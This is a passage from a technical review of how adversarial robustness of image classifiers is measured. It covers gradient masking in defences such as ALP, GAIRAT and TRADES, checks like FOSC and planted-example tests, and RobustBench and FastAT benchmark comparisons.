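Even a paper that names its attack may leave out something important, because software libraries implement the same attack differently. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. They scored each implementation on how small its successful changes were. As ε increases, robust accuracy falls, and an attack that finds smaller changes makes it fall sooner. If A is the area under this curve for one attack and A\* the area for the best results of all attacks combined, then

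$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ the limit at which the combined attacks break every image. With ρ = 0.8, ε₀ = 0.1, A\* = 0.03 and A = 0.04, optimality is 0.04/0.05, or 80%. A score of 100% means that the attack always found a change as small as the best one known.

APGD's score depended heavily on the implementation:

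| Type of limit and dataset | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART library) |
| Sum of all changes, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) |
| Largest change to any pixel value, ImageNet | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) |

The fall from 90.9% to 26% is the most striking, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats it without giving the type of limit. It applies to a limit on the sum of changes. Under the limit used for the defences above, the corresponding fall is 20 points. These scores are not robust accuracies, so the larger fall doesn't mean that a network would look 65 points more robust under ART's version. The two scores are also listed under different names, the higher for a version of APGD designed specifically for limits on the sum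 of changes and the lower for ordinary APGD.

Cinà and colleagues blame the number of restarts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original code. Under a fixed budget, the extra restarts use up passes that the attack needs to look for smaller changes. In a test at a single ε with no limit on passes, five restarts would normally make the attack stronger. The ImageNet difference is more worrying for published comparisons. The original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR, so two papers could report results for "APGD" from attacks that optimised different losses.

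Some libraries can also inflate robust accuracy by returning the altered image from the last step, even when only an earlier one fooled the network. AttackBench corrects for this by keeping the best image found. With that correction, the original APGD code and its targeted version had the two highest scores among 33 implementations on CIFAR-10 for the usual type of limit. This supports Croce and Hein's decision to build AutoAttack around APGD.

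Durgule's study of PGD recorded the loss and gradient at each of 20 attack steps for two networks, one trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at 0.2. When attacked at ε = 0.1, the networks had similar average losses at the final step (0.39 and 0.44), as one would expect from their similar robust accuracies at that ε (73.0% and 75.3%). At ε = 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but this compares losses at ε = 0.1 with accuracies at ε = 0.2.

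At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, a related measure was low when FGSM training collapsed. Durgule's networks trained on 20-step attacks, which makes a collapse less likely, but the only robustness test was PGD-20 with cross-entropy and three restarts. Without AutoAttack results, it is unclear how much of the 68.2% reflects real robustness.

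## Why can a regularised loss make a network look more robust than it is?

A network can score well under PGD because few input changes within ε fool it, or because PGD fails to find the changes that do. The second case is gradient masking, in which the gradients don't lead the attack to those changes. Very large logits can cause it, but several clear examples come from losses that add a penalty or a weighting to adversarial training.

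### Two ways to lower the same penalty

TRADES and similar losses are meant to penalise the largest difference in prediction that any change within ε can cause. Call this P\*. Finding it exactly is impractical, so training runs a short attack and penalises whatever difference that attack reaches. If g is the amount by which the attack falls short, then

$$P_{\text{attack}}(\theta) = P^*(\theta) - g(\theta), \qquad g(\theta) \ge 0$$

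Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the left-hand side. The training loss falls if P\* falls, which makes the network robust, but it also falls if g rises, which only makes the attack fail more often.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) described this problem for adversarial training with single-step attacks. If the network is flexible enough, the training loss has at least two very different kinds of minimum. In the first kind, no image near the original has a high loss, while in the second, such images exist but the attack doesn't find them. Even undefended networks easily classified the FGSM images made against networks of the second kind. Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of this kind, and ATDA's collapse at ε = 8/255 probably is too. An attack with more steps is harder to defeat, but it can still fail to find high-loss images.

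In an invented example, an image has one pixel value, which an attacker may change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction. The loss rises slowly as the change goes from −8 to +1, falls until +3, then climbs steeply, and near +8 the network gets the image wrong. PGD with a step size of 2 starts at 0 and moves to +2, where the loss increases in the opposite direction, so it returns to 0 and is still alternating between the two after 1,000 steps. A step size of 8 would reach +8 in one step. A random start works if it lands above +3, which has a probability of 5/16, so ten random restarts would almost certainly succeed. With thousands of pixel values, good starting points can be much rarer.

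### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty of this type to adversarial training on ImageNet. For a batch of m images, their loss is

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z(x_i),\, z(x'_i)\big)$$

J is the ordinary loss on a mix of clean and altered images, z gives the logits, and D measures the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its altered version. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) resembles TRADES but compares logits instead of probabilities.

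At ε = 16/255, ALP scored 27.9%, against 3.9% for the same kind of training without the penalty. (The abstract reports an improvement from 1.5% to 27.9%, but 1.5% is the score of an earlier defence.) The attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to produce one particular wrong label. They took at most ten steps of at most 2/255, too few to cross the permitted range, which is 32/255 wide.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. Their own PGD attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps with a random target class for each image, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the target label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. They also plotted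 the loss around individual images and found a bumpier surface than for an undefended network, with lower values close to the original image. PGD needed more steps to succeed on this surface, but with perturbations of up to 16/255, accuracy fell to near zero for both networks.

Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that ALP differs from PGD-AT in two ways besides the penalty: it trains partly on clean images, and its training attack aims at a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss on the true one. Either difference could weaken the defence, but they did not retrain the network with these differences removed, so their experiment cannot show which part of ALP was at fault.

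Engstrom and colleagues did not test the network behind the published 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their numbers came from other models, which they had not released. Their paper describes an Inception network, whereas Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. Strictly, the 0.6% refutes the claim of robustness only for the released network. The 27.9% still deserves little confidence, because it was measured with a ten-step attack and the released network took far more steps to break.

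### A small part of the gain may be real

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks and searched for the attack step size and number of steps that reduced accuracy most. They also tested two methods from the same work that need less computation and no adversarial images. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two randomly chosen clean images more similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The CIFAR-10 results below are for ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit, on 1,000 test images.

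| Training method | 10 steps of 2/255 | 400 steps of 4/255 | The same with 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP penalty, otherwise clean images | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Half clean, half altered images, with ALP | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Half clean, half altered images | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| PGD-AT with ALP | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| PGD-AT | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

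Logit squeezing ranked first under the default attack and last under the strongest one. Clean logit pairing fell from 2.8% to zero. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, logit squeezing scored 70.6% under the default attack, 39.0% with more and larger steps, and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. The same restarts lowered PGD-AT's score only from 92.7% to 88.0%. Histograms of the loss over those restarts show that, for some images, PGD succeeds only from an unusually good starting point, much as in the one-pixel example.

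ALP's results are mixed. When it was added to training on half clean and half altered images, it led by 3.2 points under both the default attack and the strongest one. When it was added to PGD-AT, its three-point lead under the default attack disappeared under the strongest. The pattern was the same on digits, where under the strongest attack ALP gained 1.7 points with the half-and-half mixture and lost 2.3 with PGD-AT. The penalty may just make up for the altered images that the mixture leaves out. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the remaining gain is real robustness or further masking. Each CIFAR-10 score in the last column also has a sampling error of up to about one point, because it is based on 1,000 images.

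### GAIRAT and the weight of each training image

Masking can also follow from a change in how much each image counts. Jingfeng Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proposed such a change in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT. They argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every altered image, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT measures nearness by κ, the number of steps for which an image keeps its correct label while PGD attacks it. With K steps in total, the weight on the image's loss is

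$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

GAIRAT then divides each image's weight by the total weight of the batch. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that the network already misclassifies gets a weight of almost 1 before this division, one that survives five steps gets 0.5, and one that survives all ten gets 0.00005. The last image has almost no effect on training, even if an eleventh step would have made the network misclassify it. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example of an image that looked robust by this count until an attack succeeded at step 15.

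At their best checkpoints on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT scored 57.8% under PGD-20 and PGD-AT scored 52.0%. At the end of training, the scores were 53.8% and 46.7%. This was a careful comparison by the standards of the other variants. Both methods used the same wide 32-layer network, the paper reports both checkpoints, and each score is the median of five runs that varied by about half a point or less. GAIRAT also led by 4.3 points under PGD+, a stronger attack with 40 steps and five restarts.

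In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues retrained GAIRAT with its public code. They changed the attack only by multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy loss.

| Attack | GAIRAT | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, published | 53.8% | 46.7% |
| PGD-20, logits × 10 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| PGD+, published | 50.3% | 46.1% |
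| PGD+, logits × 10 | 43.3% | 50.0% |

The multiplication made the attack stronger against GAIRAT and weaker against PGD-AT. Judged by the lowest score in each column, GAIRAT goes from about four points ahead of PGD-AT to almost three behind. The PGD-AT column mixes two networks, because Hitaj and colleagues used Mądry's released one for their own attack. Running PGD for 200 small steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's score, so the usual check of running more steps would have missed the problem.

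GAIRAT rescales the loss rather than rescaling the logits directly, and Hitaj and colleagues infer that this leaves the gradients weak. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so weak gradients alone shouldn't matter unless their values round to zero, which suggests a slightly different explanation. Training does little to separate the logits of images that have tiny weights in the loss, and the attack may then spread its effort over too many classes. Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "frog" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and "cat" is right. The cross-entropy gradient weights "dog" and "frog" at 0.33 and 0.27, so the attack pushes towards both at once. After the logits are multiplied by 10, the weights are 0.117 and 0.016, and the attack concentrates on "dog", the easier target. Large logits cause the opposite problem, and dividing them helps.

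In other tests, too, the lead depended on the attack. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), GAIRAT was less robust than plain adversarial training under CW, an attack that works on the difference between logits. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) found that GAIRAT and another reweighting method beat plain adversarial training under FGSM and PGD but did much worse under CW and AutoAttack. The paper's own reweighting method, VIR-AT, beat GAIRAT by 9.6 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. GAIRAT does provide some robustness. According to Hitaj and colleagues, a version trained with extra data scored 59% under AutoAttack, close to the 58.4% that Gowal and colleagues measured for PGD-AT with extra data on a different network.

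The GAIRAT paper concedes that its method works better against some attacks than others, and argues that nobody should expect training on one attack to protect against every other. But PGD and CW search the same region within ε, so the network was never robust on an image where CW can fool it.

### TRADES runs with misleading scores

TRADES itself sometimes masks gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li and colleagues (2024) compared accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images with accuracy under AutoAttack on test images. In some training runs, the PGD-10 accuracy was far higher than the AutoAttack accuracy. They call this overestimation probabilistic because other runs were normal. Some gap is always present. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, an ordinary PGD-AT network on CIFAR-10 scored four or five points higher under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack,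 so only a much larger gap suggests masking.

Misleading runs were more likely with

- a smaller β, the weight on the TRADES penalty
- smaller batches
- a higher learning rate
- more classes, as in CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10.

Small batches and high learning rates both make individual weight updates more erratic, which would fit a failure that appears in only some runs. The effect of β may come from the loss. With a small β, lower confidence on clean images no longer reduces the loss. This relatively favours a surface on which the attack fails, because the measured penalty stays small while the network remains confident on clean images. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

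To find out whether the attack was failing, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021). For an image x⁰ that an attack has changed to xᵏ, it is

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x - x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\langle x - x^k,\, \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x^0,\, \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

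The angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within ε if its slope stayed the same. It is never negative, and it is zero if the gradient is zero or if the attack has pushed every pixel value to its limit in the direction that increases the loss.

In the three-value "cat" classifier with score 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.5, let the loss be minus the score, so that its gradient is (−4, 6, −2). With ε = 0.03, FOSC is 0.03 × 12 = 0.36 at the clean image. One PGD step of 0.01 lowers it to 0.24, and after three steps it is zero because the loss can't rise any further within the ε limit. If the loss were instead curved, so that the first entry of the gradient was +4 at the point reached after three steps, FOSC there would be 0.24, meaning that the loss could still rise when the attack stopped.

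A high FOSC therefore means that the attack has not converged, and Li and colleagues concluded from this and other measurements of the gradients that masking caused the inflated scores. In some of the affected runs, the excess robustness under PGD disappeared without intervention as training continued. This "self-healing" led them to propose monitoring FOSC during training and adding Gaussian noise to the input images whenever it rises above a threshold. They also recommend changing the settings that make runs unstable, or training again.

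Adding noise does not always prevent masking. Mosbach and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images for both clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, and strong attacks still fooled the networks on almost every image. Unlike TRADES, neither method used adversarial images in training, so the comparison is loose, but a network trained with noise still needs to be tested with strong attacks.

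Masking is a particular problem when researchers select checkpoints by PGD accuracy. If it inflates the validation score for a few epochs, early stopping will choose a checkpoint from those epochs. Picking the best of several runs by the same score also favours masked ones. Adding a different attack to the validation step would help, even if that attack were run on only a few hundred images.

Li and colleagues' finding is limited because they used only ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 was almost unaffected. When the learning rate decreased during training, as it does in most recipes, only runs with β = 1 were unstable. Adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains against small harmful changes to the weights, did not fix the problem. The comparisons between TRADES and PGD-AT used CIFAR-10, and the later ones relied on AutoAttack or similarly strong attacks, so these unstable runs do not explain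 TRADES's lead of one or two points in those comparisons. The result most open to doubt is the score Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES with β = 1, which they measured with PGD-20, although this was also on CIFAR-10.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, repeats the explanation and describes work on gradient masking as "still evolving", but a search of online preprints found no other group that had repeated the experiment.

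### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

When an attack fails, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, removed that uncertainty by modifying the network so that every tested image has an adversarial example. Their binarization test works on one clean image at a time:

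1. Draw random points well inside the region within ε of the image, and one or more points exactly at distance ε.
2. Run all these points through the network up to its last layer, which stays frozen.
3. Replace the last layer with a new two-class one, trained to put the clean image and the inner points in one class and the outer points in the other.
4. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, run the original attack on the modified network. If it doesn't, skip the image.

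Each outer point is now a known adversarial example. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, planted or not, and an attack passes if it scores at least 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random points, about as many as the attack takes steps. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy, and passing it is weak evidence that the attack works.

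Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which better attacks could break. The test flagged eleven of the evaluations, including that of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, whose published robust accuracy of 60.15% nobody had yet challenged. The original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the modified networks, because a mistake in the code let the batch-normalisation statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score on the test and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to at most 1%.

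The test is harder when the new boundary is close to the planted point, because the region that counts as adversarial is smaller. One defence had a robust accuracy of 32.3% under PGD, 8.2% under APGD and 0.7% under FAB. As the boundary moved closer to the planted point, the test scores of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed perfect. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack passes, then checking that random guessing still does much worse than the attack.

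Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack raised the loss on the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not detect this fault because its modified network classifies every clean image correctly, which makes the predicted and true labels the same. The other evaluation was of feature scattering, whose lead over PGD-AT did not hold up under AutoAttack. In that case, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the modified networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

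The two-class design may also miss some attacks that fail on the full network. With only one wrong class, cross-entropy always pushes directly towards it. An attack could therefore pass even if it fails on the full network because its push is divided among nine wrong classes, as may have happened with GAIRAT.

The test can also show that a re-evaluation was too weak. For adversarial interpolation, the improved attack came from AutoAttack's collection and still failed the test, so the true robust accuracy may be even lower than AutoAttack's figure.

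### Cheap checks and what they miss

Most of the useful checks need only a few hundred test images and no retraining.

| Check | Masking that it exposed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Many more PGD steps | ALP, on going from 20 to 100 steps | GAIRAT, whose score barely changed at 200 steps |
| Larger steps and many restarts | Logit squeezing | GAIRAT, which kept a lead of 4.3 points with five restarts |
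| Rescaled logits, or a loss on differences between logits | GAIRAT | Bumpy surfaces, where any attack that follows gradients can get stuck |
| An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs | Logit squeezing, 27.0% to 13.6% on CIFAR-10 | The size of the problem, since stronger PGD left 1.7% |
| FOSC at the end of an attack | Unstable TRADES runs | Gradients that round to zero, and minor peaks of the loss at the edge of the region, both of which give a FOSC of zero |
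| The gap between PGD and AutoAttack | Unstable TRADES runs | Weaknesses that all the attacks share |

FOSC takes very little compute because it needs only one gradient per image. But its value also depends on the scale of the logits, so a threshold that suits one network may not suit another.

Recording the PGD step at which the network first misclassifies each image takes just as little compute. Durgule found that this separated weak and strong networks on Fashion-MNIST more clearly than average loss or the agreement between successive gradients. But if gradient masking stops PGD from working, the images appear to withstand more steps, so the measure is reliable only if the attack is effective. GAIRAT based its training weights on the same step count.

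Published checks often cover only the first two rows. *MemLoss* (2025), which reuses adversarial images from earlier in training, tested a TRADES-based network on CIFAR-10 with more PGD steps and more restarts. Accuracy hardly fell, which the paper takes as evidence that the network's gradients are not misleading. GAIRAT had also held up under extra steps and kept its lead with restarts, so these two checks add little to the AutoAttack results that *MemLoss* also reports.

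## What is left of the differences when every method is retrained in one codebase?

Even under the same strong attack, one defence can score higher than another because of its network, data or training recipe. RobustBench, the most widely used leaderboard for adversarial robustness, standardises the attack, but entrants choose the network, data and recipe. The FastAT Benchmark, from April 2026, standardises all four and compares about twenty methods retrained from scratch.

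### Many of the leading networks use the TRADES loss

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) complained that evaluation errors made it hard to identify the most promising ideas for training robust networks. They set up a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list for ε = 8/255 had 98 defended networks.

At least five of the top ten entries use networks trained with the TRADES loss. The first and third come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and the fifth and tenth from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Both papers used β = 5. The second entry is the first-placed network with an extra operation, MeanSparse, inserted after training. The table uses figures from RobustBench,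 and the numbers after WRN (wide residual network) are the depth and the width.

| Rank | Entry | Network | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.1% | 71.6% |
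| 5 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 10 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 67 | TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 79 | PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |

The leading network scores almost 21 points more than the original TRADES network, although it uses the same loss with only a slightly smaller β. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from the data, the network and the rest of the training recipe.

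The leaderboard ranks entries by the lowest score that any known attack has produced. If it used AutoAttack alone, a different network would rank first, the MeanSparse network with 75.3%. But when APGD computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the operation that MeanSparse adds, the score falls to 73.1%. On another network, the same change to the attack lowered MeanSparse's score by 3.1 points.

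The first 37 entries all used additional training images, either generated or collected from elsewhere. The best network trained on the original 50,000 images alone comes 38th, with 58.1%. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reprints the top of the leaderboard as it stood in October 2021, when the best such network scored 57.1% and the best one with external images scored 65.9%. In four and a half years, the record without additional images rose by one point and the overall record by almost eight. Researchers who want the top place now have little reason to train a very large network on the original images alone, so the one-point rise probably understates what is possible. The network that scored 58.1% is much shallower than the one that held the record in 2021.

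A fairer comparison uses only the WRN-34-10 networks trained without additional images. The best of them scores 58.0%, five points above the original TRADES network. Part of that lead is due to the original's training settings, since Pang and colleagues got 54.6% from TRADES on this architecture by raising the weight decay. The remaining 3.4 points could come from a better method, but these networks still differ in their training settings.

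PGD-AT's old entry understates its performance more. When Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD-AT, it scored 52.2%, which would rank it 71st instead of 79th.

### What generated images and larger networks add

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of data separately by training a WRN-28-10 with the TRADES loss for 400 epochs and changing only the number of generated images. A diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set generated these images. Every epoch used 50,000 images, so adding data did not add training steps.

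| Generated images | Best checkpoint, AutoAttack | Last checkpoint, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Training on generated data raised robust accuracy by ten points, several times TRADES's lead over PGD-AT when both used the same training recipe. With at least half a million generated images, it also eliminated robust overfitting, so the last checkpoint was as good as the best one. Early stopping had closed most of TRADES's original lead, but it no longer mattered with this much generated data.

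The gain levels off after about a million generated images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to use more, but a simpler reason may be the length of training. At 35,000 generated images per epoch, 400 epochs use only 14 million, so most of the 50 million were never used. When Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million images with a larger batch and extended the run from 400 to 2,400 epochs, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, extending the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best score from 54.6% to 53.1%.

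Several other choices affected the result:

- A WRN-70-16 scored 65.5% with one million images, 2.2 points more than a WRN-28-10 trained for as long.
- A newer image generator raised the score from 60.7% to 64.0%, with the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs as an earlier group had used.
- Increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 added 1.6 points when there were five million generated images. In the experiments of Pang and colleagues, which used only the original images, 128 had been the best size.

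The weight on the TRADES penalty, β, affected robust accuracy much less than the data did. As β rose from 2 to 8, robust accuracy stayed between 62.3% and 63.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.3%. Five runs with β = 5 had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the 1.1-point gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst values of β is larger than chance would explain.

Bartoldson and colleagues turned such effects into a formula. They trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, always with the TRADES loss, and fitted the loss on attacked test images as

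$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and p and q are positive. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. The fitted formula also gave accurate predictions for images from two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

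Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training images, so with a fixed amount of computation, a network with twice as many weights can train on only half as many images. By this calculation, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. Many papers attribute gains of about this size to a new loss, but this 0.9-point gain came from dividing the computation differently between weights and images.

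According to the formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% however much computation is used. Three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and on average they labelled about 64% correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.5%. Some of the attacked images showed no clear object, and others looked like an object of the wrong class, so an attack within the usual ε sometimes changes what a picture shows. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

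### Do generated images give away the test set?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that the leaderboard may overstate robustness because large generated datasets contain near-duplicates of test images. They compared images using the features a network extracts. Generated datasets resembled the test set more closely than the original training images did, and the test images with the closest generated matches benefited most from the generated data. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of them.

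The last result is the most striking, but it is weak evidence of an unfair advantage. Picking the images most similar to the test set requires looking at it, which ordinary training does not do, and images picked that way would help even if the full dataset gave no unfair advantage. The generator that Wang and colleagues used had never seen the test images, so it can't have copied them. Among 50 million generated images, some will resemble almost any photograph of a cat, and the images are generated to cover more of the possible photographs. Attacking these networks on a newly collected test set, or retraining them without the closest matches, would show whether they are equally robust on photographs taken later.

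Even if Pan and colleagues are right, the effect should have little influence on a comparison of two methods trained on the same generated images. It would mainly distort comparisons between networks trained with generated images and networks trained without them.

### A gain the size of the difference between two TRADES runs

Methods can still differ when they are trained on the same generated images. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* applied its weighting of training images to TRADES and compared the result with ordinary TRADES, using a WRN-28-10, 20 million generated images, 400 epochs and a batch size of 512. It reports 63.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for TRADES and 64.3% for the weighted version. The standard deviations are below 0.2 points, so the 1.3-point lead is unlikely to be chance.

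But Wang and colleagues had already trained ordinary TRADES with the same architecture, type of generator, batch size, and number of generated images and epochs. Their network scored 64.3%. Compared with that score, the weighting adds 0.04 points.

The two groups also used the same weight decay and initial learning rate, so the difference must come from another detail, such as β, label smoothing or the share of original images in each batch. That detail might have improved the weighted version too, so the gain may still be real. Repeated runs can't rule out a weak baseline, because every run uses the same settings.

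The two best WRN-28-10 networks on RobustBench, both trained with 20 million generated images, also score within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The network with a loss built on a modified Kullback–Leibler divergence scores 67.7%, and the TRADES network of Wang and colleagues scores 67.3%.

### One recipe for 21 training methods

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared methods that try to match PGD-AT with less computation. Most are single-step methods with some safeguard against catastrophic overfitting. They re-implemented all the methods in one codebase and allowed no additional images. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a closely related network on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

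Pan and Yao trained every method for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005, label smoothing of 0.4 and the same learning-rate schedule. They chose each checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out training images and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

They conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT. Their tables include PGD-AT both with and without weight averaging, and the conclusion depends on which version is the baseline. All scores here are under AutoAttack:

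| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| Best single-step method | 50.1% (NuAT) | 26.6% (LIET) | 19.9% (LIET) |
| Single-step methods ahead of PGD-AT | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 17 |
| Single-step methods ahead of PGD-AT with weight averaging | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 1 of 17 |

NuAT penalises inconsistent predictions around each image, and LIET removes information about the label during training. LIET scores above the stronger baseline only on Tiny-ImageNet, by 0.11 points, and NuAT never does. The Tiny-ImageNet result is a tie, since the two methods' standard deviations there are 0.09 and 0.16.

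PGD-AT with weight averaging is the fair baseline. Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging to every method, so plain PGD-AT is apparently an exception. Its score here also looks low, since Pang and colleagues got 48.5%, four points more, from PGD-AT on ResNet-18 without weight averaging. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, weight averaging raised PGD-AT's score by at most 1.4 points, whereas here the two versions differ by 6.2 points.

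The single-step methods do save a lot of time. On CIFAR-10, NuAT came within 0.4 points of PGD-AT with weight averaging while taking 42% of its training time, and LIET came within 0.5 points while taking 37%. For someone with limited computing resources, that saving is more useful than a small lead in robustness.

### Results that changed with the attack, the dataset or the seed

On CIFAR-10, seven single-step methods beat PGD-AT with weight averaging under PGD-50, though one by only 0.01 points. None of the seven stayed ahead under AutoAttack. LIET, for instance, went from 1.8 points ahead to 0.5 points behind. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 may have contributed to this change.

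SSAT, a method based on an analysis of catastrophic overfitting, scored 51.5% under PGD-50 but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. This 13-point drop, compared with less than four points for PGD-AT with weight averaging, suggests gradient masking. SSAT scored five points higher than plain PGD-AT under PGD-50 but six points lower under AutoAttack.

NuAT was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, with 50.1% accuracy, but came last on CIFAR-100 (14.4%) and Tiny-ImageNet (10.2%), behind even plain FGSM training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy also fell by almost four points when PGD took 50 steps instead of ten, while most other methods lost less than one. Pan and Yao used the same training schedule throughout, so NuAT may need different settings on the harder datasets.

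Several of the best methods ranked similarly on all three datasets, but not every method did, although the paper describes the ranking as broadly the same. GAT, which guides its attack and smooths the loss around each image, fell from eighth on CIFAR-10 to 18th of 20 on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, rose from last to seventh.

ELLE came last on CIFAR-10 because its results depended heavily on the random seed. Its mean score under AutoAttack was 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures, which would mean that training worked twice and collapsed once, and that no run scored near the mean. The failure was largely hidden under PGD-10, where the standard deviation was only 3.5 points.

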